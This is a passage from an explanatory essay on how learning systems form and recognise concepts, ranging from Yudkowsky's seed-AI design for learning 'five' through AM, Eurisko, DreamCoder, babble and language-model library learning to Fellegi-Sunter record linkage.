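None of this helps with a property that no sense detects. Yudkowsky asks how an AI with no built-in ability to count could discover what "hcfrb", "yhumd", "exbvb" and "gxqrc" have in common that "ndaxfw", "qiqa", "r", "rvm" and "zinw" lack. Each string in the first list has five letters. The AI cannot discover this by ignoring other features and attending to number, because it has no number feature.

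His answer is to build a test for "five" from simpler skills, which the AI would acquire one after another:

1. **Continuity.** Objects don't appear or vanish by themselves. Yudkowsky expects the sense to supply this as a default, as he believes it does in infants.
2. **Unique correspondence.** One peg can't fill two holes, and two pegs won't fit into one hole.
3. **Complete mapping.** Pairing up two groups is better when nothing is left over.
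4. **One-to-one mapping.** Putting unique correspondence together with complete mapping gives the relation that people call "the same number as".
5. **An exemplar.** The AI notices that every correct answer in some task matches one remembered group, one to one. It keeps that group as its example of "five" and uses the matching as its test.

With "hcfrb" as the exemplar, the AI would test "yhumd" by pairing h with y, c with h, f with u, r with m and b with d. No letters remain, so "yhumd" passes. "rvm" fails because it leaves two of the exemplar's letters unpaired, and "ndaxfw" fails because it has one letter too many.

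The order matters because each step has its own test. If the AI tried to form "five" in one step and got an answer wrong, it could not easily tell whether it had paired one letter twice, overlooked a leftover or misunderstood the task. An AI that has already practised with pegs has fewer possible causes to check.

Beck's defence of Carey relies on the same one-to-one matching. Fodor's argument applies here too, since an AI that can represent pairs, uniqueness and leftovers can express "five" before it learns anything. Yudkowsky would not have disagreed, since he thought that almost any set of building blocks is enough to construct numbers. He wanted a method of discovery that would also work for concepts unrelated to number. As evidence that the blocks are general, he pointed to Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter that solves analogies between strings of letters.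 Copycat uses correspondences and a drive towards complete mappings, but not for counting, which its designers programmed separately.

The path stops at "five", and Yudkowsky left the general concept of number out of the paper for lack of space. Carl Feynman pointed out to him that one-to-one matching sorts all groups into classes whose members match each other, and that these classes are the natural numbers.

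### Why not just program a counter?

Yudkowsky argues that the slow, learned test is better than a hand-written detector. In a few minutes, a programmer could write a detector that counts billiard balls and outputs a different label for every number up to 4,294,967,295. It could label a group of five balls, but it couldn't recognise five groups of balls unless the programmer extended it to groups. It would need further extensions to recognise five events that reach the AI through two different senses, or five of the AI's own thoughts. Each extension is easy to write, but someone has to think of it first, and there are endlessly many to think of.

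Yudkowsky names two weaknesses of such ready-made concepts. The first is opacity, meaning that the AI can't take the concept apart and make something new from the pieces. The learned test for "five" has parts that the AI can change. If the AI allows leftovers in the group under test, it gets "at least five", and if it requires them, "more than five". If it allows leftovers in the exemplar instead, it gets "at most five". (The paper swaps "at least" and "at most".) Comparing two new groups with each other gives "as many as". A random change to the programmer's detector would probably break it. Douglas Lenat had found something similar with his program Eurisko, where the hardest part was representing its rules in pieces that the program could usefully alter.

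The other weakness of a concept typed in by a programmer is that it lacks related concepts. A concept the AI has learned comes with the simpler concepts that led to it and with others like it, and these help it combine with new material. For example, an AI that has "triangle" but lacks "pyramid" will find it harder to picture a triangular light bulb.

Yudkowsky had made a related point about chess in 2000. As he understood Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, it extracted features from single positions but could not notice a pattern that recurred across its whole search. Garry Kasparov had no special sense for chess and had used ordinary vision to form powerful concepts about the board. Yudkowsky concluded that if programmers write the higher levels of a mind directly as code, those levels can never become flexible.

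### Ten gates in a row

Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI the experiences it needs to form concepts through a series of "microtasks", small tasks of increasing difficulty. Each has a solution that requires the concept the programmers want to teach. He wanted the AI to learn what a concept such as "five" is for, and thought this required discovering the concept and then using it, rather than just being shown many groups of five.

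One task for one-to-one mapping has nine pegs and nine holes, with the holes divided among three rooms in groups of four, three and two. The AI must distribute all the pegs among the rooms before it puts any into holes, and it fails if it sends the wrong number to any room.

The task for "five" consists of a series of gates. At each gate, the AI sees four groups of billiard balls, each with its own button. To choose a group, it moves a ball that serves as its hand to that group's button, and another ball, the flag, shows whether the choice was right. Then the next gate appears with new groups. The group with five balls is always correct, whatever their sizes, positions or movements.

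The AI passes when it gets ten gates in a row right on the first try. With two options at each gate, the chance of guessing ten in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, which is the figure Yudkowsky gives. With the four options of the billiards version, it is (1/4)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. A fast program could keep guessing until it got ten in a row, which would take an average of 2,046 gates with two options and 1,398,100 with four. Yudkowsky thought this was unlikely to be a problem but suggested requiring twenty gates or more if it was.

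A long run of gates screens out lucky guesses much better than it screens out a wrong rule that usually gives the right answer. A rule that is right at nine gates out of ten will pass ten gates in a row about 35% of the time, and a wrong rule that always gives the right answer will pass any number of gates.

Yudkowsky describes such a rule. Suppose the AI needs about 4 milliseconds to process each ball and can sense how long its own processing takes. Groups of five will cluster at about 20 milliseconds. The AI can then pass the test by clustering on one feature, as it did to find "red", and it ends up with the concept "things that take about 20 milliseconds to understand". It has learned nothing about matching or leftovers, and its concept will fail when objects take longer to process.

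He reports that psychologists had been misled in the same way. An experiment that seemed to show a sense of number in infants turned out to depend on the total length of the outlines in the pictures. To rule out the 20-millisecond concept, a programmer could include complicated balls, three of which take as long as five plain ones. But the programmer has to suspect that rule to design the gates against it. As with the four sightings, "five" and "20 milliseconds" group the examples identically, so the programmer can't tell from the examples which concept the AI has learned.

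### The AI has to understand the lesson first

The gates also raise what Yudkowsky calls an obvious chicken-and-egg problem. To take part, the AI must already understand what a button is and which button belongs to which group, and it can't learn these things from the gates. He assumes "for the moment" that the programmers will get round this by "cheating", which means writing a small set of concepts into the AI by hand and treating them as temporary scaffolding.

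Yudkowsky does not explain how the programmers would later remove the scaffolding. By his own argument, a handwritten "button" concept would be opaque and isolated, and everything the AI learned from the gates would depend on it. The AI could perhaps form its own concept of a button from experience and switch to that. But it would form that concept in tasks it understood only through the handwritten one, so any mistake in the handwritten one could carry over.

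### Who gets round the circularity

The AI starts with the features that mark identity, which makes premise 4 of the circularity false. The programmers have to find these features, since the design doesn't give the AI a way to discover them for itself. They can do so because they already know which appearances belong together. For example, someone who writes a sense for billiard balls can roll a simulated ball across the table and check which features stay the same. For categories, the labels come from the games.

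This is a reasonable way to build a machine, and evolution did much the same for animals. It works best where the programmers know exactly which things are equivalent, as they do in a simulation they wrote themselves. It works worst for code, which is what a seed AI most needs to perceive, because the programmers have no list of suitable features and no general test of equivalence to check a list against.

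Yudkowsky objects to handwritten concepts but accepts handwritten senses, although an AI can't take apart its sense of colour any more easily than a counter written by a programmer. In his comparison of the levels, he describes the complexity of the senses as bounded and that of concepts as open-ended, so programmers can finish building the senses. But whether that job is bounded depends on how many kinds of data the AI will meet. An AI that moved from billiards to microscope pictures or human speech would need new invariants. Either people would have to build it another sense, or it would have to build one itself, using the concepts it had learned and some labelled examples.

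### How much to build in

Yudkowsky defended all this handwork by comparing the mind to a body with specialised organs. He blamed AI's early failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain everything. He said search trees, neural networks and genetic algorithms had become standard tools because a programmer can use them without any machinery already in place. He thought they were useful for many problems but insufficient for a mind. Biology seemed to support him, since researchers had identified over 30 separate visual areas in the macaque brain. AI without senses had been tried and had not worked, but he noted that one could say the same of AI without two legs, so he was more careful about using the historical record as evidence.

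Jacob Cannell took almost the opposite position in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). A universal learning machine starts with a goal, a general learning procedure, and a prior, which makes some internal programs more likely than others before any data arrive. Cannell expects the prior to be tiny compared with what the machine learns. He thinks the human brain is largely such a machine, with some simple inborn circuits, and that its specialised regions get their functions mainly from the data they receive.

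Cannell's best evidence comes from brains that received unusual input. In a study published in 2000, researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the brain region that normally handles hearing. That region developed detectors like those of the visual areas, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as normal. Some blind people navigate by listening to echoes, and brain scans show they process the echoes largely in regions that sighted people use for vision. He also cites the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks with simple, general procedures.

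Readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that the same functions appear in the same places in nearly every human brain, that damage to one region can leave someone permanently unable to recognise faces, and that a newborn horse can run within hours. Cannell replied that regions may get their functions from their position in the brain's wiring, and that animals like horses rely more on inborn circuits in the brainstem. He agreed that the brain is "certainly not a pure" universal learner.

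The commenter also noted that the best image-recognition networks of the time had an invariant built in. They apply the same detector at every position in a picture, so a network that has learned to recognise a cat on the left can also recognise it on the right. Cannell answered that a network could do without this if it had more data or better training. Both in effect agree that built-in assumptions can reduce the need for data and that more data can make some assumptions unnecessary, but they disagree about which is better to rely on.

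Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, used the history of AI to argue against building human knowledge into programs in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly done this. It helped for a while, but programs that relied on general methods of search and learning overtook theirs as computers became faster. Sutton wanted designers to build in the ability to discover things and leave out what people had already discovered.

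As a forecast about engineering, Sutton's and Cannell's view has held up much better than Yudkowsky's. The most capable systems today learn their features from enormous amounts of data instead of having people write them by hand, layer by layer. But this doesn't show that a learner can start with nothing. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues still applies, and the image networks that Sutton praised had the built-in invariance that Cannell's critic described. With enough data, though, people now need to write very little by hand.

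### What Yudkowsky later thought of it

Yudkowsky abandoned the design, but not because of neural networks. By 2005 he was telling people who wanted to work on a seed AI that his institute would use a "considerably deeper" successor to the paper's theory. Ben Garfinkel quotes this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a critical review of Yudkowsky's forecasts. Garfinkel's impression was that the technical work from those years had not been of much clear use to AI, though he said he had not properly read the 2002 paper.

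In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky looks back on the paper, which was not printed until 2007. He writes that he thought he was writing about AI when he was really writing about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence. He had thought he opposed humanlike AI, yet he had kept looking to the human brain for ideas.

*My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) describes how Yudkowsky came to reject his early theories in general, though it doesn't mention the paper. He had been collecting clever techniques that seemed likely to work. After reading E. T. Jaynes's textbook on probability, he decided to accept only designs that he understood well enough to see why no alternative would work. None of his old theories came close to that standard, so he threw them out and began to study probability and decision theory.

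## Programs that build new concepts from a starting library: AM, DreamCoder and babble

Nobody built Yudkowsky's design, but programs that make new concepts out of old ones go back to the 1970s. In these programs, a concept is a piece of code. "Prime number", for example, can be a routine that checks whether a number is prime. The designers supply a starting library of routines, and the program makes more by combining and altering them.

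Without a camera, the system doesn't face the pawn problem, but it still has to recognize when two differently written routines are the same concept. Otherwise it will fill its library with duplicates and miss what its routines have in common.

### AM's concepts, heuristics and agenda

Lenat (1976) described AM, a program that started with 115 concepts about sets, lists and simple operations such as "delete" and "equality". These did not include numbers or a notion of proof. AM also had about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for choosing what to look into, making a new concept or judging how interesting a concept is.

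Each concept in AM was a record with about 25 slots, including its definition, examples, generalizations and worth. Most slots started blank. All AM did was pick a slot and try to fill or check it, and this work produced new concepts.

Thousands of such tasks were possible at any moment. AM kept an agenda of the tasks that some heuristic had given a reason for, and it always took the one with the highest priority. Each reason had a rating from 0 to 1,000, and one formula combined them:

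priority = (√(sum of the squared ratings) ÷ 1,000) × (0.2 × worth of the action + 0.3 × worth of the slot + 0.5 × worth of the concept)

The first factor could not exceed 1. Lenat's example is the task "check the examples of primes", with four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The squares of these ratings add up to 420,000, whose square root is about 648, and dividing by 1,000 gives a first factor of 0.648. Checking has a worth of 100, the examples slot 700 and the concept of primes 800, which makes the second factor 630. Multiplying the two factors gives a priority of 408. AM also allowed the task roughly one second of computing time for every ten points of priority.

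Lenat called the formula an ad hoc guess and found in experiments that its exact form hardly mattered. AM's choices depended mostly on the small rules that rated each reason, and Lenat had written all of them by hand.

### From equal lists to numbers

AM reached numbers by loosening its definition of equality:

1. **Testing.** AM looked for equal lists by generating pairs at random. Only 2 of 244 pairs were equal.
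2. **A reason to generalize.** One heuristic applies when a test succeeds occasionally but very rarely. It suggests that a less strict test might be more interesting. It rated this reason at three times the ratio of failures to successes, which was 3 × 242/2, or 363.
3. **Dropping a condition.** By AM's definition, two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of each list is equal too. AM dropped one condition at a time. Without the test on first items, the routine strips items off both lists in step and succeeds if they run out together, so it tests for the same length. Dropping the other condition gives "has the same first item".
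4. **Finding a standard form.** A routine called Canonize looked for a way to convert lists so that two lists have the same length exactly when their converted forms are equal. AM altered lists and watched what happened to the test. The order of the items made no difference, and neither did their values, but adding a repeated item did. AM therefore turned each list into a "bag", an unordered collection that allows repeats, and replaced every item with the symbol T.
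5. **Naming.** A list of ten items became a bag of ten T's. Lenat, who was watching, named these bags "numbers".

A bag of five T's does much the same job as the remembered group of five in Yudkowsky's path to "five".

AM then applied its old operations to the new bags. Combining two bags was addition. AM found multiplication in three different ways, one of them repeated addition, and went on to its inverse and to divisors. Another heuristic was to study the inputs for which an operation gives extreme results, so AM defined the sets of numbers with zero, one, two and three divisors. It found no examples for the first set and only the number 1 for the second. The numbers with two divisors are the primes. Those with three all turned out to be perfect squares, and AM conjectured that a number has two divisors exactly when its square has three.

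AM also conjectured that every number has only one factorization into primes, and that every even number is a sum of primes. It proved none of this, since Lenat had not designed it to prove anything. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reports that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in one hour.

AM had help from its user, who could interrupt it and send it to a different task. In one of its best runs, the user also had to supply efficient methods for finding square roots, factorizations and divisors.

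In that run, AM wrongly merged two versions of multiplication. One accepted only perfect squares, and the other accepted any numbers whose product is a perfect square. AM found only a few examples of the second, all of them using perfect squares, so it treated the two as the same concept. They are different, since 2 × 8 is 16, which is a perfect square even though 2 and 8 are not. The error did no harm in that run, but it shows that AM decided whether two concepts were the same by comparing the examples it had.

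### Why AM ran dry

Lenat thought AM's heuristics were its most serious limitation. The ones he had written for sets enabled it to reach arithmetic, but arithmetic needed heuristics of its own, and AM could produce only trivial ones by filling in templates. It also could not easily study its own heuristics, because the "if" part of each could be almost any Lisp expression, a freedom Lenat later regretted giving himself.

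Ken Haase, who rebuilt AM at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a more specific fault. Haase (1987) explains in *Discovery Systems* that a discovery program needs "closure", meaning that it can use the concepts it makes as material for making more. The heuristic that led to primes has this property, because AM could examine "numbers with two divisors" in the same way as any other concept. Canonize lacks it because it worked by making a few fixed kinds of change to a list, such as reordering or adding items, and a bag of identical T's has no structure left for those changes to reveal. AM used Canonize only once, for the step to numbers.

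Haase's own program, Cyrano, replaced the bag of five T's with the class of all lists that have five items. A later step could group these classes, for instance into odd and even. When Haase wrote, Cyrano had not got far enough to show that this worked.

Haase also pointed out that it was mainly Lenat who saw the bags as numbers. AM had a set of bags with interesting properties, and the person who named each bag made the connection between it and all the lists of that length.

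### Eurisko

With his next program, Eurisko, Lenat tried to discover the missing heuristics as well. He reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that treating heuristics as one more field for AM to explore was much harder than he had expected, and that the failure taught him why AM had worked.

AM made new concepts by editing short pieces of Lisp. It removed a recursive step, dropped an argument, or substituted one function for another. Because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, these edits often turned one mathematical concept into another. For example, one such edit turned equality into "same length". A heuristic written in Lisp is a large piece of code with no such relation to its subject, and the same edits nearly always produced a useless or harmful rule.

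Lenat therefore designed a new language for heuristics, to create deliberately the fit between language and subject that AM had by luck. The language splits each rule into dozens of small slots, with separate slots for different kinds of condition and action, so that changing one slot usually gives another rule that makes sense.

Eurisko worked in eight areas. Its best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat added 146 concepts for the game by hand, and Eurisko then ran simulated battles and adjusted its designs. It learned, for example, that energy guns were of little use, because a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organizers changed the rules, and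 a new Eurisko fleet won again in 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win.

Eurisko also had what Lenat called the recognition problem: many of its "new" concepts were equivalent to ones it already had. To detect these duplicates, it compared the slots that define a concept. If a definition was a list of conditions joined by "and", it ignored their order. If the definition was a procedure, it could run both procedures on test inputs and check whether the answers matched. Lenat said that this approach was not a theoretical solution but worked well enough in practice. Matching answers on a sample of inputs don't prove that two procedures are equivalent, and AM relied on the same kind of test when it merged its two kinds of multiplication.

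### Was the mathematics already in the Lisp?

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, found AM's performance impressive but complained that its techniques were obscure. They saw AM as an example of a wider problem, in which researchers write large programs without clearly stating what theory the programs embody, so nobody else can build on the work.

Lenat conceded much of this, agreeing that his descriptions had been sloppy in places. He explained that the 243 rules he had listed in English corresponded to about 150 blocks of code, some very big. But he thought the obscure parts mattered most, because they concerned how AM wrote and tested small Lisp programs.

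*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) takes this further by asking where the meaning of AM's concepts resides and giving the choice of representation a crucial role in discovery. If small edits to Lisp code tend to produce mathematics, then Lisp supplied a strong inductive bias that nobody had counted as part of AM's starting core. It determined how many edits separated other concepts from "equality". Eurisko's trouble with heuristics supports this explanation, since the same edits failed when the subject changed from mathematics to heuristics.

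In one experiment, Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry to AM, and it was almost as productive with them as it had been with sets. This fits the view that AM's heuristics were general. But because geometry is also mathematics, it fits the view that much of AM's success came from how well Lisp suits mathematics, too. Running AM in a language poorly suited to mathematics would be a better test.

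The computer scientist Tom Dietterich counted AM's behaviour as a success but called the program a methodological failure because it lacked such follow-up studies. Haase was kinder, and thought Lenat unusual among AI researchers for going back to find out why a famous program had stopped working.

### How DreamCoder builds a library

AM kept a concept if a handwritten rule rated it interesting. *DreamCoder* (2020), by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, describes a program that receives tasks from outside and keeps a new concept if it shortens the solutions to those tasks.

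A task is usually a few examples of what a program should do, such as the input [7, 2, 3] with the output [14, 4, 6]. DreamCoder starts with some primitives and goes round a cycle of three phases:

1. **Waking.** It searches for programs that solve the tasks, built from the functions in its library. A neural network looks at each task and estimates which functions the solution is likely to need, and the search tries those first.
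2. **Abstraction.** It looks for patterns that recur in the solutions and adds them to the library as new functions.
3. **Dreaming.** It trains the network on tasks it has solved and also on "fantasies". To make a fantasy, it puts together a random program from the library, runs it, and treats the result as a task whose answer it knows.

Ellis and colleagues call the last two phases sleep. Dreaming is a form of self-training, but its labels are reliable because each random program does produce the output it is paired with. The random programs also become more interesting as the library grows.

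The library matters because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. If a solution takes 12 choices among 10 primitives, there are 10¹², or a trillion, possible sequences. If adding five functions to the library shortens the solution to 4 choices among 15, there are only 50,625.

DreamCoder can use new functions in later programs and in later functions, so it has the closure that Haase asked for. As Fodor argued, the new functions don't expand what it can express in principle.

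### When a new function pays for itself

DreamCoder chooses the library that gives the smallest total when one adds the size of the library to the sizes of all the solutions written with it. This comes from probability theory. The most probable library *L* is the one that maximizes P(*L*) multiplied by the probability of each solution given *L*. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

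−log P(*L*) − Σ log P(solution | *L*)

Long libraries and long solutions are improbable, so each adds to the total. Counting symbols shows roughly how this works. Suppose the system has solved three small tasks and could add the function *f*(*a*) = *a* × *a* + 1. Defining *f* takes seven symbols, one for the name, one for the argument and five for the body.

| Item | Symbols without *f* | Symbols with *f* |
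|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 + 1, or *f* 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 × 5 + 1, or *f* 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 × 8 + 1, or *f* 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Definition of *f* | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **15** | **13** |

The function saves two symbols overall, so the system adds it to the library. With only the first two tasks, the total would be 10 symbols without *f* and 11 with it, so the system would leave it out. Each use saves three symbols, so *f* needs three uses to save more symbols than its definition adds.

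The rule keeps patterns that occur only once out of the library, but what it adds depends entirely on the tasks. If the designers had set other problems, *f* would have been worthless. DreamCoder has no handwritten ratings of interest because the choice of tasks determines which patterns are worth keeping.

### What DreamCoder learned

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains, including editing text, processing lists, drawing pictures, building towers of blocks and finding laws of physics.

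The text-editing test used 108 problems from a 2017 competition for programs that write programs. With ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of them before learning and 79.6% after practising on other text tasks. With the longer time and extra processors that the competition allowed, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the competition's best program.

On the list tasks, DreamCoder learned a function that finds the largest number in a list, then used it to build one that finds the *n*-th largest. It used that second function to sort lists by finding the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. It found this solution in minutes. The researchers estimated that a blind search using only the original primitives would have taken more than 10⁷⁰ years.

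The physics tasks were 60 laws and formulas from student reference sheets. The primitives were arithmetic and general operations on sequences, with no vector operations. DreamCoder first learned parts of vector algebra, such as adding two vectors, and then more specific patterns, including a general inverse-square law that fits both gravity and the force between electric charges. It had solved 93% of the tasks after eight cycles.

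In another experiment, Ellis and colleagues tested how small the core could be. They gave DreamCoder little more than the operations in the first version of Lisp, from 1959. DreamCoder could build lists and take them apart, compare, add and subtract numbers, choose with "if", and make a function call itself. The 20 tasks were typical exercises for beginning programmers.

DreamCoder solved all 20 tasks after about five days on 64 processors, or close to a year on one. It first invented "fold", which works through a list and combines the items into a result, and then "unfold", which builds a list from a starting value. From these it defined the other functions in a modern programmer's toolkit for lists, including one that measures length and one that applies an operation to every item. Computer scientists already knew that fold and unfold can serve as a basis for such functions.

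The core in this experiment was far smaller than AM's, with about a dozen primitives compared with 115 concepts and 250 heuristics. But the tasks came from people who knew what list functions are good for. Lenat and Brown's remark about Lisp also applies here, since fold is a short program in a language built around lists and recursion.

### Finding what two programs share

The symbol count depended on all three solutions having the same form. If the search had found 1 + 8 × 8 for the third task, only two solutions would match *f*. The total with *f* would be 7 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 16, against 15 without it, so the system would not learn *f*. Whether compression finds a concept therefore depends on how the solutions happen to be written, unless the system can recognize equivalent forms.

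The expressions 3 × 3 + 1 and 5 × 5 + 1 share the form *a* × *a* + 1, but neither contains it literally because they have numbers where the form has a variable. DreamCoder finds such shared forms by running function calls backwards. A normal call takes a function and an argument and puts the argument into the function's body. DreamCoder starts from 3 × 3 + 1 and finds calls that could have produced it, including *a* × *a* + 1 applied to 3, 3 × 3 + *a* applied to 1, and *a* × 3 + 1 applied to 3. The first of these functions also produces 5 × 5 + 1 when applied to 5, so it is a candidate for the library.

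Rewriting programs can reveal shared patterns that don't appear in the original code. For example, one program might double every number in a list while another subtracts 1 from every number. Written in basic Lisp, each checks whether the list is empty, changes the first item, and calls itself on the rest. One contains "first item + first item" where the other has "first item − 1". DreamCoder rewrites the first expression as a doubling function applied to the first item, and the second as a subtract-1 function applied to the first item. The code around the two functions is then identical, and extracting it gives a function that applies a given operation to every item in a list, which programmers call "map".

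This small example has around 10¹⁴ rewritings. DreamCoder goes back only a few steps and stores the alternatives in a graph of about a million nodes, where different versions share their common parts.

All of DreamCoder's rewriting relies only on the rule that a function call equals the function's body with the argument substituted in. This rule holds for every program in the language, so the designers don't need to know anything about the domain. But it can't connect 1 + 8 × 8 with 8 × 8 + 1, because these are equal only because addition is commutative, and DreamCoder's rewriting doesn't use facts about addition.

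### babble and the designer's equations

*babble* (2022) introduced a program that can use such facts. The designers give it a list of equations for the domain, such as *x* + *y* = *y* + *x*, and it looks for patterns in the solutions and in everything that the equations make equal to them. With that equation and the three solutions 3 × 3 + 1, 5 × 5 + 1 and 1 + 8 × 8, it works like this:

1. It stores the solutions in an e-graph, a data structure that keeps expressions known to be equal together in one class.
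2. It applies the equation wherever it fits and adds the results. The class that holds 1 + 8 × 8 now also holds 8 × 8 + 1. Nothing replaces the original form, so the order in which it applies the equations doesn't commit it to anything.
3. It compares classes in pairs and looks for the most specific template that fits a member of each. This step is called anti-unification. As originally written, 3 × 3 + 1 and 1 + 8 × 8 share only the template *x* + *y*, which is no use, because a call to it would be as long as the sum it replaces. With the new member, they share *a* × *a* + 1.
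4. It chooses the templates that make the total smallest, and writes each solution in whichever equal form is shortest. All three solutions now use *f*, and the total is 13 again.

A fourth solution, 9² + 1, would still be left out unless the designers had also supplied the equation *a*² = *a* × *a*.

In tests on DreamCoder's domains, babble compressed the solutions better than DreamCoder did and ran orders of magnitude faster. Not all of the gain came from equations, since babble is fast even without them.

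The equations are a partial answer to the circularity. Like the rule "colour counts" for the four sightings, they specify in advance which differences the learner should ignore. They leave open which functions it should learn, and a few equations can support a great many functions. Designers can write them easily for arithmetic or geometry, where people already know which expressions are equal, but this would be harder in a field where nobody has worked that out.

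Simple equations also cannot connect every pair of equivalent programs. The usual rules of arithmetic would not lead from the recursive Fibonacci program to the iterative one in Yudkowsky's question, because proving that they agree for every number requires induction. A designer could add an equation stating that the two programs are equal, but then the system would not have discovered the equivalence itself.

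Wrong equations do more damage here than AM's false merger did. If the designers write *x* ÷ *x* = 1 and 0 ÷ *x* = 0 but forget to exclude division by zero, then 0 ÷ 0 equals both 1 and 0, so the system puts 1 and 0 in the same class. Since *x* × 1 = *x* and *x* × 0 = 0, it then treats every number as equal to zero.

### Libraries written by language models

A language model starts with a much larger core than any of these programs because it has already learned from a vast amount of human code. LILO (2023) added a language model to a system like DreamCoder. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) describes the model as proposing promising programs alongside the usual search. Other systems leave out compression and ask the model to write functions that look useful and save them for later.

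A language model may not reuse what it adds to its library. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) examined LEGO-Prover, a system in which a language model proves mathematical theorems and stores the verified lemmas, or intermediate results, for use in other proofs.

To measure reuse, the researchers counted a lemma as reused once if it appeared in two proofs and twice if it appeared in three. They looked for exact copies, and separately for lemmas with the same name, in case the model had changed the wording. The lemmas turned out to be too specific to help with other problems, and hardly any would have been added to the library under DreamCoder's rule.

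A model might also benefit from a lemma by adapting it to a new problem instead of copying it, so the researchers worked out an upper limit on this kind of use. A lemma can help only if the system retrieves it and shows it to the model, and for some problems the system retrieved nothing that it had also used elsewhere. LEGO-Prover's advantage over simply prompting the model disappeared once the researchers accounted for its extra computing.

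TroVE, in which a language model builds a toolbox of Python functions while solving mathematics problems, has a similar history. It seemed to do much better than a model without a toolbox, but it had also used more compute. When *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* compared the two with equal compute budgets, it found that TroVE's advantage was only about one percentage point.

These results are evidence against two systems, not against libraries in general. Both systems used models from before 2025 and were tested on problems that may have had little in common with each other. DreamCoder's tasks, by contrast, came in families, so its functions had many chances to be useful.

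*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) separates the effect of compression from that of a model's prior knowledge. It compares accounts of how people invent reusable functions while they build a series of patterns. In one account, GPT-5.2 receives the target pattern, the primitives as Python functions, and any helper functions it has already written. It has up to five rounds to correct a failed attempt. Nothing rewards it for writing short programs, so any helpers it writes must come from what it learned in training about what good code looks like. A second version also receives every earlier task and solution, so it could identify structures that recur across tasks.

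A helper function written by a model like GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence of discovery than DreamCoder's "fold". GPT-5.2 learned from code that already contained fold, map and thousands of other functions, so it may be reproducing a concept from that code when it seems to invent one.

The evidence on reuse is better in robotics. In *SEAR* (2026), language models write programs that control simulated robot arms and pass a library of saved skills and written notes from one step to the next. On the first half of one series of tasks, Claude Opus reused 202 different skills, importing them 660 times over three runs. The other models reused between 26 and 126 skills. Even so, the models never used most of what the libraries contained.

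The models reused few of their old skills in a different simulator. Opus imported only 12, but it imported them 86 times in total, and they appeared in 52% of its new programs. Kimi K3 imported 14, which appeared in 42% of its new programs. GPT-5.6 Sol made only three imports of old skills, and two other models made none. The reused skills were general ones for gripping objects and controlling the arm's motion.

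The notes seem to have spread more widely than the code. When Opus wrote programs with an inherited library, between 83% and 93% of them contained names from the notes that were missing from matching programs written without one. This shows that the notes influenced the programs, but not that they improved them.

The libraries helped most on tasks that a model usually failed without one. In one set of tasks, the two weakest models gained 33 and 39 points on tasks they had solved less than half the time without a library, but only 2 and 4 points on tasks they could already do. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25 points on the hard tasks and 3 on the easy ones.

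A young library can also do more harm than good, as *f* did when it had only two uses. Kimi K3 did 26 points worse with its library than without one over the first seven steps of a series, but 24 to 35 points better from the twenty-eighth step on.

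## Matching records when nobody knows which fields matter

babble can connect two expressions that look different because its designers list the equations that make them equal. Nobody can write such a list for people. Winkler (2006), in *Overview of Record Linkage and Current Research Directions*, gives the example of one record for "John A Smith, 16 Main Street", aged 16, and another for "J H Smith, 16 Main St", aged 17. A human reader would probably conclude that both describe one person, although the name, address and age all differ. Statisticians call this task record linkage: deciding which entries in two files describe the same person. Census offices use it to find people they missed or counted twice, and medical researchers use it to follow patients from one hospital to another.

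Each record is an appearance of a person, and its fields, such as surname or year of birth, are the features. Two numbers measure how well a field identifies a person, so the circularity can be stated exactly.

### How much a field is worth

Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), defined the two numbers as probabilities:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees if the two records match, meaning that they describe the same person.
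- *u* is the chance that it agrees if they do not match.

Agreement on a field adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score. Disagreement adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each point doubles the odds that the records match.

| Field | *m* | *u* | If it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Sex | 0.98 | 0.5 | +1.0 | −4.6 |

A match on sex is weak evidence that two records describe the same person, because half of all unrelated pairs also match, but a mismatch is strong evidence that they describe different people, because clerks rarely record sex wrongly.

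A pair that agrees on both fields scores 7.5, which multiplies the odds of a match by 186. But two files that list the same 1,000 people produce a million pairs, of which only 1,000 match, so the odds start at 1 to 999. Agreement on both fields raises the chance of a match to only about 16%, so the statistician needs more fields.

Adding up the scores is correct only if the fields are independent within each group. Among matches, an error in the surname must not make an error in the address more likely. Among non-matches, a chance agreement on one field must not make agreement on another more likely.

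Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds. Pairs scoring above the upper one count as links, pairs scoring below the lower one count as non-links, and clerks examine the rest. They proved that, for any fixed rates of false links and false non-links, this rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided. But the proof assumes that *m* and *u* are already known.

### Where the circle closes

To measure *m* for surnames, a statistician could take pairs of records that match and count how many have the same surname. But the linkage is supposed to find those matches, and to do so it needs scores that depend on *m*. This is a numerical example of premises 2 and 3 of the circularity.

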